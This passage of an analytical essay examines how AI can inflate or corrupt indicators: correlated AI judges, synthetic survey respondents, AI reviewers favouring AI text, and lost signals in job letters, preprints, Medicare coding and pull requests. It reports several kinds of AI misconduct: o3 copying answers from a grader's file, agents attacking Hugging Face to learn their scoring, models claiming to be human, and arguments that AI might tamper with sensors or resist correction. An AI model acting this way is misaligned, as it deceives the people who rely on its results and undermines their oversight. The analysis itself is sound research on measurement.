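One way to understand the formula is to split each school's error into a part that all schools share, with variance *rs*², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − *r*)*s*². As *N* grows, the schools' own errors largely cancel out in the average, but the shared part remains because it is the same in every school.

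The table shows the result for 1,000 schools with a spread of 10 points each. The last column shows how many schools with independent errors would give an equally reliable average.

| Correlation | Spread of the average | Equivalent number of independent schools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 points | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 points | 91 |
| 0.1 | 3.2 points | 10 |
| 0.3 | 5.5 points | 3.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two schools, makes the average about three times as unreliable. Adding schools hardly helps once the correlation is substantial. At 0.3, the average of a million schools would still have a spread of 5.5 points, because the average can never be more precise than that of 1/*r* independent schools, where *r* is the correlation.

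Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same reasoning to nine models from seven companies that judged how pairs of sentences were related. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so their nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if they had erred independently.

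Gaming mostly pushes scores up, so it inflates a national average even when schools act independently. But independent gaming is predictable. If schools gain varying amounts that average 5 points, the national figure will be about 5 points too high every year, and a ministry that discovers this can subtract 5. If all the schools rely on one AI system, the inflation might be 2 points one year and 12 the next because the system's developer released a new version. The ministry then can't tell whether a rise in the average comes from better teaching or a software update.

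### Cross-checks, comparison groups and league tables

Meyer and Gupta's advice to use several indicators works only if gaming one of them leaves the others accurate. If the same AI system prepares pupils for the exam, drafts their coursework and writes the school's reports for inspectors, it may find a way to game each indicator, and averaging them then gives little protection.

The checks can also fail together if the inspectors use AI. Suppose two AI systems check the same coursework and each misses 8% of the faults. If their errors were independent, both would miss about 0.6% of the faults. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, both would miss nearly 5%. A similar problem arises if a school and its inspector use similar models. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a marker gives too much credit to less accurate models, because it accepts wrong answers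 that it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues give an example in which a large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on a test with known answers.

Using models from different suppliers helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview at all. When the employers used different AI models, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuited to the job. Mixing more and less capable models worked better in the study by Hossain and colleagues. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same questions, a vote of the three most accurate models was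 right slightly more often than a vote of all eleven, so independence isn't the only thing that matters.

Uniform gaming also removes the comparisons that researchers use to detect it. Courty and Marschke could link the timing of job-training files to poor results because some centres manipulated the timing much more than others. If every centre had used the same software to choose the date, the researchers would have had little variation between centres to study and no ungamed figures for comparison.

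Uniform gaming can do less damage to league tables than to national totals. If every school gains exactly 5 points, their order stays the same, and parents who use the table to choose a school lose nothing. The gaming distorts judgments that depend on the level of the score, such as whether standards are rising nationally or whether a school has passed the minimum needed to stay open. But the gains are unlikely to be equal in practice. A school that already scores 98 out of 100 can gain only 2 points, and a school that doesn't use AI gains nothing. Since some models game much more than others, a school's rank might also depend partly on which AI supplier it chose.

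### How a small group can change a rule that learns

The scoring rules discussed so far stayed fixed while people gamed them. But many online platforms learn their rules from users' data, so people who act alike can change the rules themselves. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group needs to be.

Suppose a website for freelancers trains software to recognise people's skills from their résumés. The members of a group all put an unusual symbol in their résumés and list themselves as web developers. The software learns that the symbol goes with web development, and from then on tends to label anyone who uses it a web developer. The group can be small because it only has to outweigh the few people who use the symbol for other reasons and have other skills. If the software learns perfectly from its data,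 the trick works for at least this share of people:

1 − *u*(1 − *a*)/*a*

Here *a* is the group's share of all users, and *u* is the share of ordinary résumés that contain the symbol. If one in 10,000 ordinary résumés contains it, a group that makes up one in 1,000 users can expect the trick to work at least 90% of the time.

Hardt and colleagues tested whether a group could control software's predictions by changing its résumés, using nearly 30,000 real résumés and more than 2,000 training runs. When the group could change both the text and the listed skill, it needed fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, or 0.5%. When it could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the résumés that already listed the target skill, or 1% to 5% of the total. Even then, the software predicted the skill but did not reliably rank it first. Training the software for longer made it easier to control,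 because it learned the planted pattern more fully.

People find this kind of coordination difficult. Joining a group takes effort, and those who stay out may still share the benefits, so a group may never grow large enough to succeed. *Sync or Sink* (2025) also found that the mistakes members make weaken the group's effect, especially when they concern the labels. Copies of an AI model could follow a common plan precisely, and nobody would have to persuade each one to take part.

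Acting alike by accident is not enough, however. In the text-only version, the group adds the symbol only to résumés that already list the target skill. If an AI writing assistant put the same phrase into every résumé, regardless of the person's skills, the phrase would not help the software predict skill. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the theory to several groups and showed how conflicting goals weaken each group's effect. They also cite research showing that some privacy-protecting training methods make such groups less effective. The result is a serious warning for platforms that train software on data their users can edit, but it doesn't apply to an exam with a fixed mark scheme.

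### Human gamers share methods too

Sceptics can reply that correlated gaming is not new. Test-preparation companies teach the same techniques to thousands of pupils, and tax advisers sell the same scheme to many clients. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) mentions sellers who pay people to write fake positive reviews. People's judgements are also correlated without any coordination. In Kohli's study, the models' judgements were equivalent to two independent votes, while people's were equivalent to between four and six, depending on the dataset. People were therefore more independent than the models, but far from fully independent.

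One change is that a new method of gaming the indicator could spread faster. A consultant has to find and train clients, so a new method spreads over months or years. English schools took about three years to adapt to a new exam, which gave the regulator time to study the early changes while most scores were still informative. Copies of an AI model could all adopt a method on the day it appears, and the indicator might lose its value without this warning period.

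When many AI agents start gaming an indicator in the same way at the same time, the sudden change is easier to notice than a gradual one. A rise in marks of 2% a year can pass for better teaching, but a jump of 10 points in every school within a month would make most ministries suspicious. Uniform gaming is also easier to trace and stop. If a thousand schools submit coursework with the same odd structure, an examiner who recognises it in one school can search for it in the others, and a single rule change may stop it. The company that supplies the AI system might also be able to block the trick for every school.

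Tests of AI models provide some evidence for this. METR described the gaming it saw in 2025 as straightforward and easy to detect, and o3 often explained in writing what it was doing. In one of Thaman's tasks, o3 had to find certain records in a large log, but instead copied the answers from a file that the marking software used. Once o3 could no longer reach that file, it solved the task honestly. Across the benchmark, simple fixes like this reduced gaming by about 88% without making the models less successful.

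These repairs worked because Thaman had the correct answers and a full record of what each model did, but a ministry often has neither. If every school's score rises and nobody has an independent measure of learning, officials may credit their latest reform. A superficial repair can also make matters worse, because all the copies may switch together to a reworded version of the trick, as many of the plans did in Liu and colleagues' loophole experiment. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it gaming may teach it to game less visibly, and suggests repairing the scoring program instead.

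The sceptics are therefore most likely to be right where an institution can compare the indicator with the goal in a sample that the AI has not affected, such as pupils tested face to face, and can change the rule soon after it finds a problem. Uniform gaming then makes the institution's work easier, because one investigation covers every school. The pessimists have the better case where the institution depends on national totals, checks them with similar AI models and needs years to change anything. Such an institution would be worse off if all schools cheated in the same way than if each cheated differently.

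## Can AI alter the measurement itself?

An institution can catch gaming by comparing its indicator with a sample that AI has not affected. Such samples become harder to find if AI can change the measurement as well as the thing being measured.

Schools show the difference. If teachers drill pupils for a test, the score rises but the marking stays sound, because the pupils wrote those answers and a second examiner would give them about the same marks. If teachers alter the marks afterwards, as in the American scandals described earlier, a second examiner would get a different result. A ministry can write a better test if it knows the current one is too easy to drill for, but it may not notice that marks have been altered, so it can take much longer to start revising anything.

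AI could affect a measurement at four points. For example, a health ministry might judge hospitals partly by a patient survey and partly by written reports.

- Responses: software could answer the survey in place of patients.
- Evaluator: a language model that grades the reports could favour those that another model wrote.
- Records: a system that keeps a hospital's files could enter a convenient date or leave out a complaint.
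- Revision: when the ministry decides how to change its indicator, AI could produce the advice, pilot results or public comments on which it relies.

### A respondent that isn't a person

The best-known evidence about survey responses comes from *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025, *PNAS*). Westwood built a "synthetic respondent" to test whether software could pass for a person in an online survey.

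It had two parts. One read each page of the survey, including pictures and sound, and entered the answers with human-like reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The other was a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which chose the answers. For each survey, the model received an invented identity, with an age, sex, race, education, income, home state and political party. It also kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. For example, one invented 88-year-old grandmother reported having three children but spending no time at children's sports events, because her children had grown up. The model used the same general instructions, about 500 words long, for every survey.

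Survey companies use attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood had a language model answer 20 of these checks as each of 300 invented people. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. To save time, Westwood collected most answers directly from the model, without the part of the system that imitated a person's typing. The pass rate therefore shows that the answers were convincing, but it provides little evidence about whether the imitated typing was convincing.

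Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging about 1,600 people each. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. If a candidate leads by one percentage point among 1,600 people, the lead is 16 people, and 17 extra answers for the opponent reverse it.

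Most social indicators are harder to move than that. If 60% of 1,600 people say they are satisfied with their lives, adding 30 fake "satisfied" responses raises the figure only to 60.7%. That increase would matter little unless a minister had promised that satisfaction would rise this year.

### How many respondents are machines?

Survey researchers replied that Westwood had shown less than his title suggests. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, software that completes a survey after someone gives it a link, and software that stays undetected on a survey company's panel and takes part repeatedly. Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is much harder, because the better companies track each member's identity, device and behaviour over time. *PNAS* rejected the reply. One of its authors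 works for the survey company Prolific, and another used to advise the company.

Rothschild and colleagues also objected that Westwood had withheld his code. In a draft from October 2025, he offers the code that generated the answers and withholds only the scripts that entered them into survey websites, to prevent misuse. But a critic would need those scripts to test whether the software could remain on a real panel.

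A Prolific-funded study found little contamination. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggested they came from old-fashioned scripted bots rather than chatbots, which did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders test the tool.

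Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide more independent evidence. They gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often each test wrongly flags a human, and kept the five that worked best. These included checks on typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people don't see. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share who did ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that draws on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed online were probably people pasting in text or looking up answers.

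The tests caught every commercial AI agent that worked alone, even with an improved version of Westwood's instructions. When a person helped, one of these agents passed in a third of its runs. The tests also caught all six agents built by outside experts who had not seen the survey. They never caught the agent built by a seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about 8 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned.

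Within about a year of Westwood's paper, researchers had replaced checks that AI passed almost perfectly with checks that it mostly failed. This short revision lag supports the sceptics. The new checks also changed a result. People on Mechanical Turk had seemed far more tolerant of AI use in surveys than people interviewed in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the flagged responses.

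Zhang and colleagues consider the undetected agent too slow and costly to be a threat. That is convincing for someone who wants the $1, but a government or campaign that wants to change a poll would pay for the result. At $6.23 each, the 52 false answers in Westwood's hardest case would cost about $324. The government or campaign would still have to obtain accounts, get them into the sample and know the tests in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise researchers to keep varying their tests, which is close to the random replacement that Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos recommend for performance measures.

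People still cause much of the problem with online survey data. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman of the survey company CloudResearch found that many apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who wanted the money.

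Surveys that anyone can join through a public link are much more exposed to false responses than managed panels. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes an Australian survey about foot care, launched in September 2025, for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. They received 32 in three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had written most of the responses. The jump was too large to miss, but a few dozen false responses might have looked like successful recruitment.

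Public consultations are open in the same way. In Max Weiss's experiment on the Medicaid website, mentioned earlier, his program wrote more than half of the 1,810 comments that officials received about a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. When Weiss later asked people to tell the program's comments from real ones, they did no better than chance. He did this in 2019 with a much weaker language model than those now available.

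### Do AI evaluators prefer AI writing?

Applicants and researchers already use AI to write more letters and papers. If institutions use AI to judge this material, the AI evaluation may introduce another distortion.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models produce their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI became common. The models then chose between versions of the same résumé, and strongly favoured their own over the human original. On the researchers' measure, the bias ranged from 67% to 82% in the major models after allowing for content quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés.

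DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own writing over that of other models, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference. Two simple changes reduced the bias against human writing by 17% to 63%: telling the model to ignore who wrote the résumé, and letting smaller models, which are worse at recognising their own writing, vote alongside it.

A similar preference appears in other settings. In *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), language models chose between comparable items, one described by a person and one by a model. On average, the models chose the AI-described item more often than people did.

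For scientific papers, the most worrying result comes from a simulation. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 human-written papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, had an AI system write papers on the same topics, and gave both sets to AI reviewers. The reviewers accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones, even though nobody had run the experiments that the AI-written papers reported. The system had predicted the results to save time and money.

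Human judges then compared 15 pairs of papers, preferring the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written paper 33% of the time. This comparison probably exaggerates how much human judges and AI reviewers disagree, because Li and colleagues chose the pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also selects the reviewers' largest errors, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

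Wording alone can affect the score. When Li and colleagues had AI polish 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, just short of the pass mark of 6. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on 504 ICLR 2026 papers, rewritten to sound more or less confident. All six scored the less confident versions below the originals, and two, including GPT-5.5, also scored the more confident versions above the originals.

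Evidence from real peer review suggests there is no such favouritism. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences, using word frequencies to estimate which texts AI had helped to write. Its initial results also seemed to show favouritism. The table gives average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025.

| | Review without detected AI help | Review with AI help |
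|---|---|---|
| Paper without detected AI help | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| Paper with AI help | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviewers rated AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than other reviewers did, but rated the remaining papers only 0.25 points higher. This difference arose because AI-assisted reviewers were lenient towards all weak papers, and more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. When Sharma and colleagues compared papers of similar quality, AI-assisted reviewers no longer favored AI-assisted papers.

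These findings can both be true, because Xu and colleagues held an applicant's qualifications fixed and let the models decide alone, whereas at real conferences a person usually decided the score, with AI assisting. Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written entirely by AI barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, and that reviewers who merely used AI were much less lenient. But leniency towards weak work also does damage because it makes scores bunch together. Meyer says indicators lose their value this way even when nobody is gaming them.

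### Records and categories

Many indicators come from records that staff keep as part of their work, such as the date a trainee's file closed or the category of a crime. If an organisation lets an AI system write these records and rewards it for the resulting figure, the system is reporting on its own work.

An AI system could improve an indicator without recording anything plainly false. Suppose one burglary in ten is ambiguous, for example because someone broke a window but took nothing, and officers record half of these cases as burglary and half as criminal damage. A system that always chose criminal damage would cut recorded burglary by about 5% without preventing any crime. Individual officers decide such cases differently, but copies of one system might decide them all the same way.

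METR reported in August 2026 that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, their main aim seemed to be learning how their evaluation was scored. The evaluation was a test of AI systems, not an official statistic, so the incident does not show that AI will tamper with crime figures or hospital records. But it is a reason to keep the software that pursues a target separate from the software that calculates the result.

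### Influence over the next indicator

An institution that distrusts its indicator has to choose a replacement, and AI can affect the evidence for that choice. Westwood repeated a survey experiment on whether Americans are more willing to support a military strike against a country that isn't a democracy, this time with a language model answering. The model correctly guessed the purpose of the study in about 85% of trials. Its answers supported the researchers' hypothesis by 22 percentage points more than people's answers had in the original experiment. In a second experiment, on welfare, the difference was only 3 points.

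Nobody had told the model to confirm anything. If a ministry tests a new questionnaire online and some of the respondents are machines, the pilot may therefore look successful because their answers match what the questions reveal about the ministry's hopes. Unlike random wrong answers, which would usually make a new indicator look worse and prompt more work on it, these answers would make it look better.

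AI-generated comments could have a similar effect if the ministry held a public consultation on the new indicator. A hospital group that benefits from the old indicator could submit thousands of different objections with little effort. However, lobbyists have long organised letter-writing campaigns, and officials can respond by weighing arguments instead of counting letters.

Clarke describes a more distant danger in his argument about AI opposition to correction. A sufficiently general AI system might cut funding for research into AI that can pursue hard-to-measure goals, or weaken the influence of people who want to change its objective. There is little evidence of this yet.

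### Would anyone notice?

Clarke argues that people who tamper with a measurement tend to get caught. His example is CompStat, a system for tracking crime that New York's police introduced in 1994 and other American forces copied. Commanders' careers came to depend on the figures, and some officers failed to record crimes or recorded them as less serious ones. Clarke thinks the tampering was discovered because people can at least partly understand most human institutions. He fears that tampering by AI could be harder to see, because nobody can easily tell why a machine-learning system did what it did.

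The CompStat case also shows how much the discovery of manipulation can depend on luck. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in Brooklyn, secretly recorded his superiors, and a newspaper published the recordings in 2010, about 16 years after CompStat began. An AI system that misclassified crimes might have no colleague to report it. But it could leave a complete log of its decisions, which police officers do not.

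Rohin Shah replied that AI systems are easier to inspect than people, partly because researchers can examine the numbers inside a model but not those inside an official's brain. Another commenter called this the wrong comparison, arguing that it is easier to learn why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's software showed a post to a particular user, because one can question the editor and ask other editors what they think. Shah expected developers to train future systems to communicate in ordinary language and behave in roughly human ways, which would make such questioning possible. The commenter doubted that these systems could compete with ones trained purely to raise a business metric.

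Whether Shah's point helps an institution depends on who runs the AI. A police force that runs its own classification software can keep the logs and test whether changing one detail of a case changes its category. A polling company that receives 1,600 answers from strangers sees only the answers. It also can't rely on asking respondents whether they are human. Westwood told nine models to pose as people, then asked them to type one number if they were human and another if they were AI. Seven mostly gave the human answer.

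Christiano has argued that an AI system judged by its sensor readings may find it easier to control the sensors than to improve the world. But in the comments under his 2019 post, he wrote that most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through early stages that leave hints. A weaker AI could recognise these hints and give the system a low score, so training would discourage the behaviour before the system became good at it. He thought this protection would eventually fail, though probably quite late.

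The survey research fits this expectation fairly well so far. Crude contamination was easy to see, as in the foot-care survey, and better-made agents mostly failed tests that were new to them. The exceptions were an agent whose designer had studied the tests and some runs in which a person helped the software. But Christiano's early warnings depend on someone looking for hints and penalising them without teaching the system to hide them. METR sees the same danger in punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it. A pollster can penalise only by refusing an answer, and whoever sent it then learns that the attempt failed.

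### Measurements that are harder to reach

Westwood recommends that researchers who need reliable data return to more controlled methods. The strongest protection is for the researcher to choose who takes part. Anyone can try to join an online panel, perhaps many times, but in a probability sample the researcher draws addresses or telephone numbers at random, so an attacker can't volunteer. Even someone who controlled one address in every 1,000 could expect fewer than two places in a sample of 1,600. Westwood thinks such samples are probably immune to the kind of attack he describes.

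Surveys that select people at random are slower and more expensive, and many people refuse to take part. Britain's Labour Force Survey, which supplies the official unemployment rate, selects households at random, but so few responded by 2023 that the statistics office temporarily suspended some of the survey's figures. Households that respond online can also have a chatbot answer the questions.

An interviewer who visits in person can see who is answering, but home interviews are expensive. If an online response cost $2 and a home interview cost $500, to use invented figures, a budget of $100,000 would buy 50,000 responses or 200 interviews. With 200 interviews, a figure near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. That is too imprecise to track a country's wellbeing from year to year, but it is enough to show that something is wrong if the online survey reports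 70% and the interviews report 50%. Detecting smaller distortions would require more interviews. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 1,070 and cost more than $530,000.

Identity checks cost less, but Westwood notes that they threaten privacy, especially in surveys on sensitive subjects, and prove only that a person started the survey, not that the same person finished it. Locking the screen during the survey, as some exam software does, is impractical on the phones that many people use. Harder puzzles would exclude people with less education or weaker English before they excluded AI.

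When a metric measures something other than opinion, an institution can send someone to check it. An inspector can count the patients in a corridor or listen to a pupil read aloud. Volkswagen's cheating on diesel tests, mentioned earlier, was an early case of software corrupting a measurement, and a physical check exposed it. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University reported that they had put portable instruments in three diesel cars and driven them on ordinary roads, where the two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The researchers did not need to understand the software to find this, because they measured the exhaust outside the test conditions it was written to detect.

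## Who is ahead where AI already inflates indicators?

Chatbots became widely available when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Several indicators have lost value since then, and a few fields have dates for both the loss and the institution's response. Most of these indicators are much older than chatbots, so it makes more sense to count gaming time from the arrival of AI than from the indicator's introduction.

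### Application letters

Employers have long treated a careful application letter as a sign of a good worker. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how such a signal can work. It has to take effort, but less for able people than for others, so that only able people find it worthwhile.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested how AI affected this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. The study covered about 61,000 small coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. A language model scored a large share of the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they responded to the job. Letters that a worker had copied almost unchanged from an earlier application got no credit for responding to the job.

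Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation better than average raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $26, on jobs with bids between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value better letters, because workers who spent longer on a letter wrote better ones, and workers with better letters were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

Until late 2022, a letter that scored three points higher raised the chance of getting the job by 30% to 40%. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after April 2023, when Freelancer.com introduced its own AI letter-writing tool. By spring 2024, a higher score no longer predicted a five-star rating.

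The letters' scores varied more than before, but a high score no longer indicated effort. Letters from the site's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT, and the workers who spent longest on an application with the tool got the lowest scores.

Each employer could discount letters independently, without waiting for a central body to revise anything. Employers also gave more weight to reputation. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers valued a reputation score one standard deviation higher as much as a $28 price cut before ChatGPT and a $46 cut in 2024. But reputation is a poor substitute for letters. Everything employers can observe about workers apart from their letters and bids explains only about 3% of the variation in their ability, and newcomers have no record. Freelancer.com was in the best position to make letters informative again,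 but it was offering the AI tool to paying members.

To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert simulated the 2021 and 2022 market without letters. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs and the least able fifth got 14% more. Wages fell by 5%, partly because more able workers tend to have higher costs and lose out when everyone competes on price. The simulation removed letters completely, whereas employers in 2024 still gave them some weight.

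Employers lost nothing overall in the simulation, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. The actual completion rate after ChatGPT was 99% of its earlier level. The letters may have mattered less to employers than to able workers, or AI may have helped weaker workers finish jobs they would otherwise have failed.

### Papers, preprints and grant applications

Good writing has served as a similar signal in science. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from three archives, up to June 2024. They estimated which papers AI had helped to write by comparing the words in each abstract with those in human-written abstracts from before 2023 and in GPT-3.5 rewrites of those abstracts.

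After their first AI-assisted paper, scientists posted more papers than similar colleagues who had not adopted AI. The increase was 36% on arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields, 53% on the biology archive bioRxiv, and 60% on the social science archive SSRN. AI may not have caused the whole increase. A scientist may turn to AI because she already has several papers to finish. The method also detects adoption only when someone posts a paper, so it tends to identify adopters during productive periods.

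Even if AI caused the increase, some of it isn't gaming. Scientists with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43% to 89%, depending on the archive, while scientists with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries gained 24% to 46%. If AI lets a biologist in Seoul publish results she previously struggled to write up in English, her publication count becomes a better guide to her research. But a committee comparing two scientists' publication counts can't tell which papers came from more research and which only from faster writing.

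The evidence on writing quality is more worrying. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of prose by the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same reversal.

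An editor who knew which papers AI had helped to write could still treat complex prose as a bad sign in those papers. Without that knowledge, she sees AI-assisted and other papers mixed together, and the opposite relationships between complex prose and quality in the two groups partly cancel out. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may instead rely on an author's reputation and university, much as employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation.

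*Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and reports a turning point in 2024, when vocabulary became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler. The loss of this signal was therefore visible within about two years of ChatGPT's release.

Institutions have mostly responded to the number of documents rather than to the loss of the signal. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, reported evidence that AI had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). It issued a notice limiting each lead researcher to six applications a year and ruling out applications that AI had substantially developed. *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* (Norton, 2025) dates the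 notice to 17 July 2025. The rules took effect ten weeks later, on 25 September. NIH did not say when the surge in applications had begun.

The cap does not constrain most researchers, since few submit more than six applications a year. It could make a prolific researcher drop her weakest ideas, but someone with only three ideas can submit them all. Reviewers can therefore learn little from the cap about most of the applications that remain.

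The ban on AI-written applications is meant to protect the signal itself, but NIH has to detect AI writing to enforce it. Mistakes could have serious consequences, because the penalties after an award include suspending the grant and an investigation for misconduct. NIH also forbids its peer reviewers to use AI for their critiques (NIH, *Apply Responsibly*, 2025), so the supply of careful human reading remains limited.

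In October 2025 arXiv tightened its rules for computer science. According to the news site 404 Media, it was receiving hundreds of review articles, which summarise other people's research and are easy to produce with AI. Anyone submitting a review article or position paper must now show that a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it. arXiv presented this mainly as stricter enforcement of old rules, which may explain why it could act so quickly. The rule delays publication on arXiv, so a position paper about a current dispute may be out of date before a journal accepts it. It also shifts the checking to journals and conferences, which have too few reviewers themselves.

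### Why a cap is only part of a repair

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* contains a model that separates the problem of volume from the loss of the signal. In the model, reviewers properly check a share *q* of papers and judge the rest by appearances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true quality is

1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)² *r*)

Here *r* is the variance of the errors in judging by appearances divided by the variance of the real differences between papers. If reviewers check everything, the correlation is 1 however misleading appearances are. If they can check only a fixed number of papers, *q* falls as submissions rise.

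The next table uses invented numbers. AI doubles the number of submissions and also makes appearances twice as misleading.

| Situation | Share checked (*q*) | Error ratio (*r*) | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 50% | 4 | 0.71 |
| After AI, no response | 25% | 8 | 0.43 |
| Cap halves submissions | 50% | 8 | 0.58 |
| Better signal, no cap | 25% | 4 | 0.55 |
| Cap and better signal | 50% | 4 | 0.71 |

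In this example, the cap recovers only about half of the loss AI caused. The rest remains because a polished paper is still a less reliable sign of good research than it used to be.

In the model, authors gain more from improving appearances when reviewers check few papers, and past a certain point their best choice is to put no effort into the truth. A journal's reputation gives no protection, because it reflects how thoroughly reviewers checked papers in the past. This result is theoretical and assumes that authors care only about their scores, though many scientists presumably also care about being right.

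### Diagnoses and Medicare payments

In American health care, the corresponding indicator is a risk score that estimates how ill patients are from the diagnoses in their records. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, pays private insurers a set amount for each member, adjusted by this score. When doctors record additional serious diagnoses, the score rises and the insurer earns more.

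Hospitals and clinics have recently adopted AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported that after adopting one it recorded 14% more diagnoses per visit that count towards risk scores. One hospital group's own report is weak evidence, and it doesn't show whether the records became less accurate. A scribe may record a heart condition that the doctor discussed but forgot to write down, or a mild problem that makes no difference to the patient's care, and either can raise the score.

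Medicare already rescales the scores every year so that the average in traditional Medicare, where the government pays doctors directly, stays at about 1. If scribes add diagnoses equally everywhere, this should remove most of the inflation, much as English exam boards do by raising grade boundaries.

The correction fails if private insurers' members gain more diagnoses than other patients. To offset this, Medicare cuts all private insurers' scores by 5.9%, the legal minimum. In March 2024 the commission that advises Congress on Medicare estimated that these scores were about 20% higher than those of similar patients in traditional Medicare. Officials could have made a larger cut but never had, so a slow method of correction was not the obstacle here. Insurers that inflate their scores also get the same cut as those that don't.

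The larger revision was much slower. In February 2023 Medicare proposed a new risk model that used about 2,000 fewer diagnosis codes. Insurers objected, and Medicare phased the model in over three years, giving it a weight of one third in 2024, two thirds in 2025 and full weight in 2026. The phase-in gave insurers time to adjust, but until 2026 Medicare still based part of its payments on the model it wanted to replace.

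Medicare built the new model in response to coding by people. Medicare used diagnoses from 2018, before AI scribes were common, so the model can't reflect the scribes' effect. If AI spoiled the scores within a year and each revision took three years, the scores would be informative only a quarter of the time, by the formula in the first section. Nothing yet suggests that scribes spoil the scores that quickly.

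### Pull requests, commits and finished software

Software companies often count pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes to a program that colleagues can review before someone merges them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers at the company, which the paper does not name.

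The average active developer wrote 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the monthly average of 21.2 in early 2025. The company's own measure, which counted only merged requests and included engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

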